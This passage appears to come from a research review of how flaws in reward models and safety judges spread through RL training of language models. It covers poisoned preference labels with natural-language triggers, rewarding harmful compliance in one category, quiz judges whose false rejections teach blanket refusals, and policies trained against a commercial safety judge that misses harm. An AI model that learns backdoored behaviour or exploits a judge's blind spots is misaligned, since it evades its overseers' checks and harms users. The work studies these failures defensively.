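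Natural wording doesn't explain why this attack needed far fewer reversed labels than the earlier one with a secret word. Dutta and colleagues also trained policies with a fixed rare word as the trigger, and with 1% of the labels reversed, those policies gave harmful answers to 62% of requests containing it. Confining the attack to violent requests may have lowered the threshold, as confining it to murder did in the earlier experiment. The two experiments also used different models and measures of harm.

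The advantage of the natural triggers is how widely they work. The policies trained with the rare word gave harmful answers to 42% and 44% of violent requests with angry wording, although they had not learned to associate anger with reward. The policies trained with angry triggers did so more often, by 15 to 22 percentage points at 1% and 23 to 26 points at 10%. They had learned something about a kind of request, not just a string of characters. Dutta and colleagues found the same with DPO when they tested angry outbursts about topics absent from training, and again when they replaced anger with fear.

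It is unclear whether the harmful behavior stayed limited to violent requests with a trigger. The "unintended harm rate" was about 22% for both PPO models at 1%, but only 50 of the 200 prompts used to measure it were violent requests without a trigger. The other 150 were ordinary requests for help, 50 of them with a trigger attached. Since 22% of 200 is 44 answers, the rate on violent requests without a trigger could be anything from 0% to 88%. The results also don't include a policy trained on unaltered labels, so they don't show how harmful these models would have been without the altered ones.

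Dutta and colleagues found PPO slightly less vulnerable than DPO. *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) found the two about equal when 10% of the labels were corrupted at random. The DPO results are therefore a reasonable guide to what a policy would learn from a reward model, but they don't replace a direct test.

### Rewarding harm in one category

A harm category is the subject of a request, whereas a trigger is something added to the request. In *Behind Harmful Compliance*, Kabir and Tiganj (2026) rewarded two safety-trained chat models, one Qwen and one Llama, for answers that violated a safety policy. In one set of runs, each model was trained only on prompts from one of six categories: criminal activities, deception, fundamental rights, privacy, security risks, or violence and extremism. They tested every resulting model on 16 categories, and another language model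 scored the harm in each answer from 1 to 5.

The harm spread to almost every category. The mean score across all categories was about 4.6, and the trained category scored only slightly higher than the rest. The main exception was the model trained on privacy requests.

The judge would have rewarded harm in any category, and only the choice of prompts confined the training to one, so this is not quite a test of a judge with a single blind spot. The policy had no reason to refuse any of the prompts, so there was no covered region. The training also had no KL penalty. Kabir and Tiganj used only a handful of prompts per category and didn't repeat the runs with different random seeds, so the exact scores are less reliable than the overall pattern.

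Their other tests suggest why the harm spread. Similar models, rewarded for harm across several categories, still judged whether harmful requests violated safety policies much as the original models did. When they were told to consider safety before answering, the average harm score fell from 5.0 to 1.0 for the Qwen model and from 5.0 to 2.7 for the Llama model. The training apparently changed how the models responded to harmful requests but left their ability to recognise harm largely intact. Khursheed and colleagues saw something similar in their models' written reasoning. If a model relies on the same habit of refusing across many categories, rewarding it for dropping that habit in one category would weaken it in all of them.

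On harmful requests, the activations of models trained on different categories resembled each other more than they resembled those of the original model. This similarity is consistent with a shared mechanism but doesn't prove one. If the models had learned a separate exception for each category, their activations would have been more likely to diverge.

### Why one hole stayed narrow and the other spread

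Rando and Tramèr's policies learned to give harmful answers only when a trigger was present, while Kabir and Tiganj's became harmful in general. At least three differences between the experiments could explain this. Rando and Tramèr's policies still lost reward for harmful answers to requests without the trigger, they had a trigger to mark when harm was rewarded, and they came from models without extensive safety training.

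The missing penalty is a plausible cause, because without it nothing in training marks where the exception ends. The best evidence comes from experiments that didn't use reinforcement learning. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) took models that refuse harmful requests and trained them to make their own refusals less likely in one category. In another version, they added refusals from the other categories to the training data. The table gives the percentage of requests that one of the models, Mistral 7B, refused.

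| Requests tested | Original | Cybersecurity refusals removed | "Safety" refusals removed | "Safety" removed, others rehearsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | 67 | 6 | 10 | 70 |
| "Safety" | 94 | 64 | 37 | 41 |
| Bias | 97 | 95 | 40 | 57 |
| Toxicity | 100 | 99 | 97 | 94 |
| Medical and legal | 46 | 40 | 17 | 26 |
| Privacy | 28 | 28 | 10 | 18 |

Removing refusals about cybersecurity mostly reduced refusals in that category, but it also caused some loss on "safety" requests, a broad group drawn from general collections of harmful prompts. Removing the "safety" refusals reduced refusals in nearly every category. Rehearsing the other refusals restored those on cybersecurity completely and those on bias partly, while "safety" refusals stayed low. Opposing examples can therefore limit the spread, but they don't always stop it. Because the rehearsed examples covered the affected categories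 directly, the results don't show whether rehearsal would protect a category that was left out.

The differences between the columns also show that a missing penalty isn't enough to predict how far the harm will spread. The cybersecurity run also had no opposing examples, but its harm stayed fairly narrow. Mushtaq and colleagues compared the model's internal representations of the categories before training and found that "safety" overlapped with all the others, while cybersecurity was similar mainly to "safety". The harm spread in the same pattern. A blind spot in a broad category may therefore be more dangerous to related categories than one in a specialised category.

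These figures may also explain Kabir and Tiganj's privacy exception. Mistral refused only 28% of the privacy requests before any intervention, and the Qwen model that Mushtaq and colleagues tested refused 32%. If Kabir and Tiganj's models also answered many privacy requests from the start, training with the reward had less refusal to reduce. This is only a guess because the two teams used different prompts, but the original models' refusal rates on the training prompts would show whether it is right.

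*Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) describes another case in which opposing examples helped. The researchers wanted a model that was hostile only to questions about body weight, but early versions were hostile to every safety-related prompt, including those about suicide. After the researchers added similar questions that called for normal answers and adjusted the training schedule, the hostility stayed on target at least 95% of the time and appeared in responses to at most 5.4% of normal queries. The added examples may not explain all of the improvement, since the schedule also changed.

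In one condition of *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained only on requests with a trigger, and safety on plain requests stayed near its starting level. A penalty on plain requests is therefore not always necessary to confine the effect to the trigger. However, their trigger was long and conspicuous, and probably much easier to recognise than a topic. Wang and colleagues used a common question word as the trigger, also with little training against the behaviour elsewhere, and the effect spread to requests without that word.

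The starting models differed. Rando and Tramèr's policies had learned to converse from the same preference data, so they may have learned to refuse at about the same time as they learned the exception. Kabir and Tiganj's models already tended to refuse, and the reward could only weaken that tendency. But this tendency isn't enough by itself to make harm spread, since Khursheed and colleagues' model had it too and its exemption stayed mostly narrow. Guo and colleagues' models had also had safety training.

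Studies disagree about how much earlier safety training affects a related problem, broad misalignment, in which a fine-tuned model gives harmful responses to questions unrelated to its fine-tuning data. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) compared a safety-trained version of GPT-4o with one that had never learned to refuse. After supervised training on incorrect answers, both showed broad misalignment to a similar degree. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* found that training against refusals often caused more broad misalignment in models without earlier safety training. Neither study measured how compliance spreads from one harm category to another.

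The next table sets out what happened under each combination of marker and opposition.

| What marks the rewarded region | Training also opposes harm elsewhere | Nothing opposes harm elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| A trigger or style | Narrow with a secret word and with mathematical form | Narrow with a long, conspicuous trigger |
| A harm category | Partly contained, but not tested with reinforcement learning | Broad with reinforcement learning |

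The lower left cell is the closest to a real safety judge that misses one category, but none of these experiments fills it with a reward that approves harm in one category and penalises it in the others. The evidence so far suggests that the harm most likely spread broadly because the reward didn't penalise it elsewhere. How noticeable the trigger is seems almost as likely an explanation, since a clear enough marker seems to contain the harm without a penalty.

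Four runs from the same starting model would separate the two explanations. The reward would favour harmful answers to triggered requests in two runs and to fraud requests in the other two. In each pair, one run would penalise harmful answers to all other harmful requests, and the other would leave those requests out. If the penalty keeps the harm narrow, harm should stay narrow in the fraud run with penalties and spread in the triggered run without them. If the trigger keeps it narrow, harm should stay narrow in both triggered runs and spread in both fraud runs. Repeating the four runs with starting models that refuse more or less firmly would test the third explanation. Every run would need the same KL penalty, because Rando and Tramèr used one and Kabir and Tiganj did not.

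### Changes beyond refusal

Rewarding compliance can have effects that a count of harmful answers misses. *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* examines "helpful-only" models, which developers train to comply with every request, for example to measure dangerous abilities that refusals would hide. The researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models to answer harmful requests, first with examples and then with reinforcement learning. They added math problems to preserve general ability.

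The models developed some misalignment, which generally grew during training. The Haiku model, for example, often expressed a wish for greater capabilities. The models also tended to agree with users' delusions, and they kept answering harmful requests even when their instructions explicitly told them to refuse. Yet when asked about a harmful answer afterwards, they very often expressed regret, so they had learned to comply without adopting a consistent view of themselves as models that should comply.

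A control experiment suggests that the harmful data was responsible. When the researchers replaced that data with the same amount of harmless data, the models rarely answered harmful requests and showed no serious misalignment. The control covered only the supervised stage, so it doesn't show how much the reinforcement learning added.

The researchers reduced some of these side effects by writing a constitution for a helpful-only character and training the models on questions about it alongside the harmful requests. The models then showed less misalignment and regret and were more willing to refuse when instructed to, although many still endorsed delusions. What a policy learns from a reward for harmful answers therefore depends partly on what else the training teaches it about how to behave.

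Kabir and Tiganj found a different side effect, in which their models pretended to do things they couldn't. One responded to a request to send an email as if it could, although it had no means of sending anything. In a test about things that don't exist, the Qwen model accepted the false premise 99% of the time, up from 61% before the training, and the Llama model 97%, up from 16%. The reward had favoured going along with requests, and the policies did this even where no harm was involved. Fifty more training steps that rewarded admitting a limitation cut the rates to 79% for Qwen and 2% for Llama, but both models still answered most harmful requests.

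## Twelve rejected quiz answers and the loss of a whole category

None of the experiments on triggers and harm categories trained a policy against a judge that is wrong about one subject and right about neighbouring ones. Yue and Vance did this with their quiz questions. Nothing in their data is harmful, and a blind spot leads to needless "I don't know" replies, but the experiment has tighter controls than most work on harm.

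### The quiz and its judges

Yue and Vance trained two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in 814 GRPO runs. In a typical run, the policy trained on 750 questions from one of three public trivia collections. It saw each question about five times and wrote eight short answers each time. An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected one 0, and "I don't know" 0.5, so answering had a higher expected reward than "I don't know" when the judge was more likely than not to accept the answer.

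The main judges were four open-weight language models: Qwen3.5, Mistral-Nemo, Gemma 4 and OLMo 2. Each was given a question and a proposed answer, but no answer key, and asked whether the answer was correct. It accepted the answer if its probability of "Yes" exceeded a threshold. With the threshold at 0.5, the judges rewarded 18% to 55% of the wrong answers on PopQA, the dataset used for the main results, and most of the policies trained with them rarely abstained. The researchers therefore added stricter settings. In the "matched" setting, the judge accepted as many answers as were correct according to the answer key. In two others, it accepted about 50% or 35% of all answers.

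A judge that accepts fewer answers than are right must reject some right ones, however accurate it is, so its blind spot lies in which right answers it rejects. If a share $\rho$ of the answers is right and the judge accepts a share $A$ of all answers, it must reject at least $1 - A/\rho$ of the right ones. About 83% of Llama's PopQA answers were right before training, so a judge that accepts 35% of all answers must reject at least 58% of the right ones.

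The judges were especially likely to reject correct answers that named the capitals of states that no longer exist, such as Belgrade for Yugoslavia. Not knowing the answer only partly explains such rejections. On TriviaQA, another question set, the Qwen judge could itself answer at least two thirds of the questions on which it had rejected a correct answer.

To test the policies on new questions, Yue and Vance asked for the capitals of 270 former states and 65 present-day ones, which they had never used in training. They counted only capitals the policy had answered correctly before training, which left 187 former and all 65 present-day capitals for Llama. The PopQA training questions included twelve former-state capitals that the policy already knew. The table shows how Llama's results changed as the Qwen judge became stricter.

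| Judge's setting | Right training answers rejected | Of the twelve capitals, rejected | "I don't know" on ordinary new questions | New former-state capitals refused | New present-day capitals refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default threshold | 13% | 2 | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Matched | 26% | 6 | 26% | 42% | 0% |
| 50% accepted | 42% | 8 | 48% | 88% | 0% |
| 35% accepted | 56% | 11 | 61% | 98% | 1% |
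| Answer key instead of judge | – | 0 | 10% | 2% | 0% |

General caution accounts for some of this. Yue and Vance also trained policies with an answer key that rejected right answers at random, and compared runs that abstained equally often. The Llama policies trained with the random key refused 54% of the former-state capitals, compared with 98% under the judge at its strictest. For the Qwen policy, the figures were 18% and 82%.

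The default threshold had almost no such effect. Across all four judges and both policies, no blind spot appeared at settings that made the judge reject less than 5% of correct answers. A judge can therefore be somewhat biased against a category without the policy learning to avoid it.

### Changing only the twelve verdicts

Making a judge stricter changes its verdicts on many questions, so the table can't show that the twelve capitals caused the loss. Yue and Vance therefore copied a judge's rejections into a fixed list and used the list as the reward. This frozen judge had the same effect as the live one. The Qwen policy refused 82% of known former-state capitals with both the live and the frozen Qwen judge. Yue and Vance then edited the list by hand, changing only the verdicts on the twelve capitals.

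The next table shows the share of unseen former-state capitals that the policies refused, with the range across runs in brackets. The matched list copies the Qwen judge and has three runs per figure. The 35% list copies the Mistral judge and has two runs per figure.

| List | Of the twelve, rejected | Llama refuses | Qwen refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matched | 0 | 5% (0–13%) | not run |
| Matched | 12 | 90% (79–100%) | not run |
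| 35% accepted | 0 | 31% (9–54%) | 15% (12–17%) |
| 35% accepted | 4 | 85% (79–91%) | 41% (34–48%) |
| 35% accepted | 8 | 91% (89–93%) | 81% (78–83%) |
| 35% accepted | 12 | 97% (95–98%) | 76% (67–85%) |

This is the two-judge test from the start, with former-state capitals as the uncovered region. They make up 1.6% of the training questions, and in the matched setting the lack of coverage raised needless refusals on new questions about these capitals by 85 percentage points. Present-day capitals were almost unaffected, with refusals between 0% and 6% in every row.

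The matched comparison is more convincing because Llama kept nearly the whole category when the list accepted the twelve answers. With the stricter list, one of the two Llama runs lost 54% of the category even when the twelve were accepted, presumably because the list rejected so many other right answers. The size of each step between rejecting none and rejecting all twelve is also uncertain, because each figure comes from only two runs. But every run with all twelve rejected lost more than every run with none rejected.

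When the judge rejects a right answer, it trains the policy to refuse. Suppose the policy correctly answers "Belgrade" seven times and says "I don't know" once. If the judge accepts Belgrade, each correct answer has an advantage of +0.38 and the refusal has −2.65. If it rejects Belgrade, each correct answer has −0.38 and the refusal has +2.65. This is a reversed verdict rather than a silent hole, because the judge has ranked the refusal above the right answer.

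Other lists show that the location of the rejections matters more than their number. One kind rejected entire question types but no capitals. Policies trained on it said "I don't know" to 66% to 72% of ordinary new questions but refused at most 2% of the former-state capitals. Another list kept the Mistral judge's number of rejections but scattered them across questions. Llama trained on this list refused 95% of the former-state capitals and 60% of the present-day ones, compared with 96% and 5% when trained on the faithful copy. Qwen refused far fewer with the scattered list (32% and 4%) than with the copy (77% and 13%).

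Llama thus learned a sharp boundary only when the list rejected former-state capitals and accepted most others. The accepted capitals marked where the exception ended. Kabir and Tiganj rewarded harm without such counterexamples, and the harm spread to almost every category.

### Errors on single answers and errors on a kind

When the judge made the other kind of mistake, rewarding wrong answers, the policies mostly memorised individual cases. Yue and Vance used an answer key that also rewarded 35% of wrong answers, chosen by a hash, which makes an effectively arbitrary but repeatable choice. They tracked wrong answers that the untrained model had given in 2 to 7 of 32 attempts. On training questions, such an answer became the policy's final answer in 21% to 26% of cases if the key rewarded it, and in 0.5% if it didn't. On new questions, wrong answers that the hash would have rewarded were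 no more common than other wrong answers.

Policies also had to see the same question repeatedly to memorise its answer, but they could pick up a blind spot without that repetition. Policies that saw 3,840 questions once each learned the strict Qwen judge's rejections about as strongly as policies that saw 750 questions five times each.

To compare errors of different kinds, the researchers divided each error's effect on new questions by its effect on training questions. A value of 0 means the policy learned only the individual cases, and 1 means the effect was equally strong on both sets of questions.

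| What the judge gets wrong | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Rejects as many right answers as a real judge, on scattered questions | −0.05 |
| Rewards wrong answers chosen by a hash | 0.01 |
| Rejects right answers on a random half of each question type | 0.04 |
| Rewards wrong answers that the other judges don't | 0.09 |
| Rewards wrong answers that all the judges reward | 0.26 |
| Rejects right answers as a strict judge does | 0.17–0.27 |
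| Rewards wrong answers of five or more words | 0.67 |
| Rejects most right answers on eight visible question types | 0.77–0.87 |

Errors transfer when they follow a feature of the question or answer that the policy can detect. A real judge's rejections score well below the hand-placed ones, probably because they mix broad patterns with quirks specific to single questions. Deleting a whole harm category from a safety judge would create a more sharply defined blind spot than most accidental ones, so the experiment could overstate how fully accidental blind spots transfer.

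The scale also shows that both false rejections and false accepts can transfer to the trained policy. Rewarding long wrong answers, for example, is a false accept that transfers well. When Yue and Vance tested the two kinds of error against each other directly, the difference in transfer was 0.04, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.27. False rejections are more dangerous in this quiz because they more often follow a pattern. A strict judge tends to reject all the right answers to a question, while its false accepts depend more on the particular answer.

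In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) found a possible mechanism while studying rewards for mathematics problems. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, less than 1% of the change in the model's output on a problem came from that problem's own contribution to the update, and the rest came from the other problems. A wrong verdict therefore matters mainly if it pushes the update in the same direction as other wrong verdicts. Flipping up to 30% of the verdicts at random left the direction of the update intact, but flipping the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it.

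In the quiz, however, even random rejections can add up, because they all make the same reply, "I don't know", more attractive. The answer key for one collection, NQ-open, matches text against short reference answers and wrongly rejects 37% to 39% of correct answers, across all kinds of question. Llama policies trained on it abstained on 70% of new questions, and four of six Qwen runs ended up answering "I don't know" to everything. Refusal similarly fits any harmful request, so a safety judge's scattered false rejections might make a policy more cautious in general without making it lose any particular category.

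Trained policies also don't pick up a good judge's information about individual answers. Yue and Vance compared each trained policy with a simple rule that made the untrained model abstain on the questions where its 32 sampled answers agreed least. Policies trained with the answer key scored 0.8 points below this rule on average when both abstained equally often. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, similarly found that training a model to abstain picked out wrong answers about as well as a strong confidence estimate applied afterwards. In their tests, about 84% of the answers that either method withheld would have been wrong.

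### Going further than the judge

Llama policies often refused more of the category than their judge rejected. At the 35% setting, the Gemma judge would have rejected 63% of the former-state capitals on the new list, but the Llama policies trained against it refused 91%, including 84% of those the judge would have accepted. But the OLMo judge at its matched setting rejected 44% of these capitals, and the Llama policies trained against it refused only 7%.

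The reward for "I don't know" explains some of this rounding. If the policy can't tell which capitals the judge will accept, it gets the most reward by refusing all questions of that type when the judge rejects more than half of the right answers, and by answering them otherwise. A test with hand-placed rejections fits this explanation. Rejecting 80% of the right answers to one type of question raised refusals on new questions of that type by 39 percentage points, while rejecting 50% raised them by 10.

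But the rule can't fully explain the results. The Mistral and OLMo judges each rejected five of the twelve training capitals in the matched setting, yet Llama ended up refusing 38% of new former-state capitals with the Mistral judge and 7% with the OLMo judge. Individual runs with the Mistral judge ranged from 24% to 67%. In Yue and Vance's test, a prediction based only on expected reward explained the differences between strict judges less well than guessing the average.

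The Qwen policy didn't exaggerate its judge's rejections in the same way. With strict judges, its refusal rate on former-state capitals exceeded the judge's rejection rate only once, by one percentage point. But it still refused 31% to 58% of the capitals its judge would have accepted, so it too had learned something about the kind of question, not just the individual verdicts.

### A loss that averages hide

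The usual scores barely reveal the missing category. In the matched comparison, Llama said "I don't know" to 6% of ordinary new questions when the list rejected the twelve capitals, and to 8% when it accepted them. Only 11 of the 750 ordinary test questions asked for a former-state capital that Llama knew, and the three runs that lost the category refused 11, 11 and 8 of those.

The average score fell from 74.1 to 71.4 points out of 100. Someone might notice the drop but wouldn't trace it to the capitals. Refusing ten more known answers out of 750 lowers the average by only about 0.7 points, so most of the drop came from other questions or from variation between runs.

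Even the strictest judges mainly changed which questions the policies refused. Across the three collections, policies trained against these judges withheld 25.5 known answers per 100 questions, compared with 26.6 for policies that were trained with random rejections and abstained equally often.

Counting a judge's rejections by kind of question before training can reveal some of these losses. The count, together with five test examples, pointed to questions of the form "In what country is X?". Yue and Vance then gave 2,569 new PopQA questions to the policies they had already trained. Llama policies trained with the strict judges refused 83% of the country questions that the untrained model had answered confidently and correctly. Those trained with random rejections refused 42%, and those trained with the answer key refused 3%. For Qwen, the figures were 52%, 27% and 4%.

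The count can miss a narrow kind of question within a broader one. Capital questions had the lowest rejection rate of the ten kinds examined for Llama because most of those in training were about familiar countries. Yet the fresh capital questions, which were mostly about obscure places and former states, showed the largest loss beyond that caused by random rejections.

In an earlier test, policies trained against the strict Qwen judge also refused to name the capitals of many little-known present-day places. The policies seem to have stopped naming the capital of anything that isn't a familiar country, a wider category than "former states". If a safety judge missed insurance fraud, the policy might likewise learn an exception that doesn't exactly match insurance fraud.

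### The answers are still there

The policies could still name the capitals when Yue and Vance blocked the words that begin a refusal. Trained with the strict judges, Llama correctly named 95% of the capitals it had refused to name before, and Qwen 90%. The policies trained with hand-edited verdicts gave similar results. The reward had changed what the models did with an ability they kept, as it had in Khursheed and colleagues' policies, which could still recognise harm.

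The KL penalty helped preserve the policies' ability to answer correctly. Two Llama policies trained on TriviaQA with a lenient judge and no KL penalty answered 39% of new questions correctly when they couldn't refuse, compared with 75% for the untrained model. The four Qwen policies that had come to say "I don't know" to every question answered only 4% correctly when forced to answer, down from 26%.

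### Five judges, or none

A panel of judges should help if its members make different mistakes. Yue and Vance trained policies on the majority vote of five judges, with the panel set to accept 35% of answers. The panel was better than its members at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve capitals. Llama refused 95% of unseen former-state capitals and Qwen 85%, about the same as with a single strict judge.

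The judges shared most of their false rejections. When one of the four main judges rejected a right answer, at least two of the other three also rejected it in 61% to 88% of cases, compared with 16% to 36% when that judge accepted a right answer. A less strict panel might do better. If it were set to reward as many wrong answers as single judges do when they accept half of all answers, it would reject only two to four of the twelve capitals. The researchers didn't train a policy with this panel.

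Overlapping errors of this kind are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one statement follows from another. The formula for the number of effectively independent votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

where $k$ is the number of judges and $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was worth about 2.2 independent votes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) puts a panel of ten open-weight judges at about 3.5. False accepts overlap as well: Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found that a strict panel of judges from three families still accepted 55% of the wrong answers that a policy had learned to pass off on its own judge.

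When Claude Sonnet 5.5, a more capable judge, graded the answers, the policies refused no questions about capitals that they could answer before. The Qwen judge also caused no visible damage when it was given the reference answer and used its default threshold. But when the researchers made that same judge accept only 35% of answers, its rejections again carried over to new questions, so giving a judge the reference answer doesn't protect a category if the threshold is too strict.

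A policy can also be trained without a judge. Before training, Yue and Vance sampled 32 answers to each question from the model. If at least 20 agreed, they used the majority answer as the key for that question. Otherwise, they rewarded only "I don't know". Policies trained this way refused 9% (Qwen) and 11% (Llama) of the questions about former-state capitals. In five of the six combinations of model and trivia collection, they scored either above policies trained with the real answer key or within 0.7 points of them.

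The sixth combination, Qwen on TriviaQA, was 3.4 points worse because the model was overconfident. Its answers reached 50% accuracy only when 29 of 32 samples agreed, so a cutoff of 20 rewarded many wrong ones. Raising the cutoff fixed this case, but finding the right one takes some labelled questions. Stricter voting can also cause the loss it was meant to avoid. When all 32 samples had to agree, the Qwen policy refused 24% of the former-state capitals and the Llama policy refused 59%.

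Longer training may cause other problems. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), models rewarded for agreeing with their own majority answers on mathematics problems improved at first, but their performance could then collapse. Majority voting also carries over the starting model's existing judgments. Using it for safety would mean relying on that model's judgments about harm, which may have the same gap as the judge's.

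### From refused capitals to missed harm

False rejections trained the quiz policies to refuse too much. A safety judge that misses fraud raises the opposite worry, that its false accepts will train the policy to refuse too little. The closest parallel in safety training also involves excessive refusal. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, trained models by example to refuse harmful requests. The models then also refused more than 20% of harmless requests that sounded harmful, such as "How to kill a python process". The refusals spread because training on a harmful request changed the models in much the same way as training on one of these lookalikes would have.

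Some evidence from the quiz points in the other direction. On NQ-open, strict judges still rewarded enough wrong answers for Yue and Vance to test whether a judge's leniency spreads. In 18 of 20 comparisons between judges, policies answered new questions more often when only their own judge would have rewarded the wrong answer. They had learned which questions were worth attempting, rather than particular wrong answers, and a policy might learn in the same way which harmful requests are worth answering.

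For that to happen, the policy first has to produce harmful answers during training. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied which of a judge's false accepts a policy exploits first. For each kind of flawed answer, they multiplied how often the starting policy produces it by how often the judge accepts it. In all 12 of their main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The judge's error rate alone identified that flaw in only six. In the quiz, the policy could always produce the reply that the judge wrongly favoured, because the instructions told it to say "I don't know" when it didn't know.

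The rejected capitals amount to reversed verdicts, so the quiz doesn't show what a policy would do with a silent hole. The results apply more directly to a hole with leftover helpfulness, where the judge also ranks the replies in the wrong order.

The numbers may not hold for other models. In 446 further runs with three smaller models, the effect of the rejections also spread, but less strongly. The main results all concern short factual answers, where a policy can recognise the kind of question from a few words. Harmful requests within a category can look much less alike.

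Yue and Vance attempted a task closer to safety. They had both untrained models answer 1,200 harmless and 500 harmful requests from ten categories, with the option to refuse, and had two judges score the answers. They expected the judges to reject harmless answers mainly in certain categories, but no category's rejection rate was more than 10 percentage points above the median. They concluded that the task couldn't test the mechanism and trained no policy on it. Even a successful version would have measured excessive refusal again. If they had edited the verdicts for one category by hand, as they had done with the capitals, they wouldn't have needed a natural blind spot and could have produced false accepts as easily as false rejections.

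## Training against a safety judge with a measured blind spot

Yue and Vance dropped their safety task because their judges didn't treat any category much worse than the others. Lee and colleagues used an existing blind spot in a commercial safety judge. They measured it on human-labelled responses, trained policies against the judge, and tracked how much of the remaining harm the judge missed.

### Thirty missed responses

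The judge is Jev, a product of the company TypeSafe. It takes a prompt, a response and a question with fixed answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text, which makes it cheap. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) found that ordinary language-model judges cost 16 to 325 times as much for the same grading.

A developer can accept such a judge's confident verdicts and send only the uncertain cases to a stronger judge. Lee and colleagues set the confidence threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 calibration examples. A response therefore passes without a second check if Jev's estimated probability of harm is below 0.07, and the harmful responses that pass this way are Jev's blind spot.

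On WildGuardTest, a public set of responses with human safety labels, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and confidently flagged no harmless ones. A newer version confidently passed 29 of the harmful responses. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would cut the misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses, but 63% of all responses would then need the stronger judge.

Adding a second judge helps only if it catches what Jev misses. Lee and colleagues tested two open safety classifiers, Llama-Guard-3 and WildGuard, with thresholds set so that each gave uncertain verdicts as often as Jev. Llama-Guard-3 confidently passed 15 of Jev's 30 misses, and WildGuard passed 16. Llama-Guard-3 misses 10.9% of harmful responses overall, so if its errors were independent of Jev's, it would have missed about 3 of those 30.

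Some of this overlap probably comes from borderline responses that are hard for any judge, or from mistaken human labels. But judges often share errors outside safety too, as when the five-judge vote kept rejecting the same capitals in the quiz. On essays, conversations and other graded material, Rao and Callison-Burch found that language-model judges repeated 96.0% of Jev's most confident errors, compared with 50.3% expected if errors were independent. Kohli tested nine judges and found that all nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

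### The share and the amount of missed harm

Suppose a policy writes $N$ responses to harmful prompts, $H$ of them are harmful, and the judge confidently passes $M$ of the harmful ones. Lee and colleagues track two numbers:

$$\text{share} = \frac{M}{H} \qquad\qquad \text{amount} = \frac{M}{N}$$

The share is the fraction of the remaining harm the judge misses. The amount is how often a harmful prompt leads to harm the judge misses.

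The share of harmful responses that the judge passes can rise while the total number it passes falls. In an invented example, a policy writes 1,000 responses early in training, of which 200 are harmful and the judge passes 20 of those. Late in training, 40 of 1,000 are harmful and the judge passes 12. The judge now passes 30% of harmful responses, up from 10%, but harmful responses that pass have fallen from 2% to 1.2% of all responses. Training has removed most of the harm that the judge catches and a smaller part of the harm that it misses, so the remaining harm is more concentrated in the blind spot, as in the fraud example.

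If the judge had passed 30 of the 40 late harmful responses, the amount would have risen to 3%, which would be an escape even though total harm had fallen by four fifths. Neither total harm nor the share can distinguish these cases, since the share rises in both.

### The training runs

Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO for 300 steps. At each step, the policy wrote eight responses to each of 32 prompts. The prompts came from a pool of 12,000, of which 40% were harmful, 30% were harmless but sounded risky, and 30% were ordinary requests.

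On harmful prompts, the main reward was one minus Jev's probability of harm. On harmless prompts, it was one minus Jev's probability that the response was a refusal. The researchers varied this reward by turning Jev's probability of harm into a yes/no verdict, using a different judge, or adding a helpfulness score on harmless prompts. They ran each version twice per policy, though some versions used only Llama.

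Two reference judges measured the harm: primarily Qwen3Guard, the Qwen team's safety classifier, and also gpt-oss-120b, a larger relative of the model that Khursheed and colleagues trained. Lee and colleagues compared the first 50 steps with steps 150 to 299. No run repeated a prompt, so the late figures come from prompts the policy had not yet trained on.

The table shows the amount of missed harm, as a percentage of responses to harmful prompts, according to Qwen3Guard.

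| Reward on harmful prompts | Policy | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev's probability | Llama | 1.48 → 0.54 | 1.74 → 1.30 |
| Jev's probability | Qwen | 1.62 → 1.19 | 1.14 → 0.45 |
| Jev's probability (helpfulness score on other prompts) | Llama | 1.25 → 0.47 | 1.43 → 0.47 |
| Jev's probability (helpfulness score on other prompts) | Qwen | 1.34 → 0.42 | 1.02 → 0.03 |
| Jev's yes/no verdict | Llama | 2.41 → 3.93 | 2.00 → 3.74 |
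| gpt-4o-mini's yes/no verdict | Llama | 1.67 → 2.71 | 2.17 → 2.60 |
| gpt-4o-mini's yes/no verdict | Qwen | 1.58 → 1.45 | 1.74 → 1.51 |
| Jev's probability, gpt-4o-mini's verdict when Jev is unsure | Llama | 1.58 → 2.59 | 1.65 → 2.27 |
| Jev's probability, gpt-4o-mini's verdict when Jev is unsure | Qwen | 1.46 → 0.80 | 1.29 → 1.25 |
| WildGuard's probability | Llama | 0.27 → 0.21 | 0.16 → 0.21 |

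With Jev's probability as the reward, the amount fell in all eight runs in the table and in three more Llama runs with other training settings. The fall was statistically significant in seven of the eleven runs. According to gpt-oss-120b, the amount fell in ten of the eleven.

Missed harm's share of all harm usually rose in the same runs. In the two Llama runs in the top row, missed harm fell by 64% and 25%, while other harm fell by 72% and 78%. Training therefore made the policies safer even where Jev confidently misses harm, but less reliably than elsewhere.

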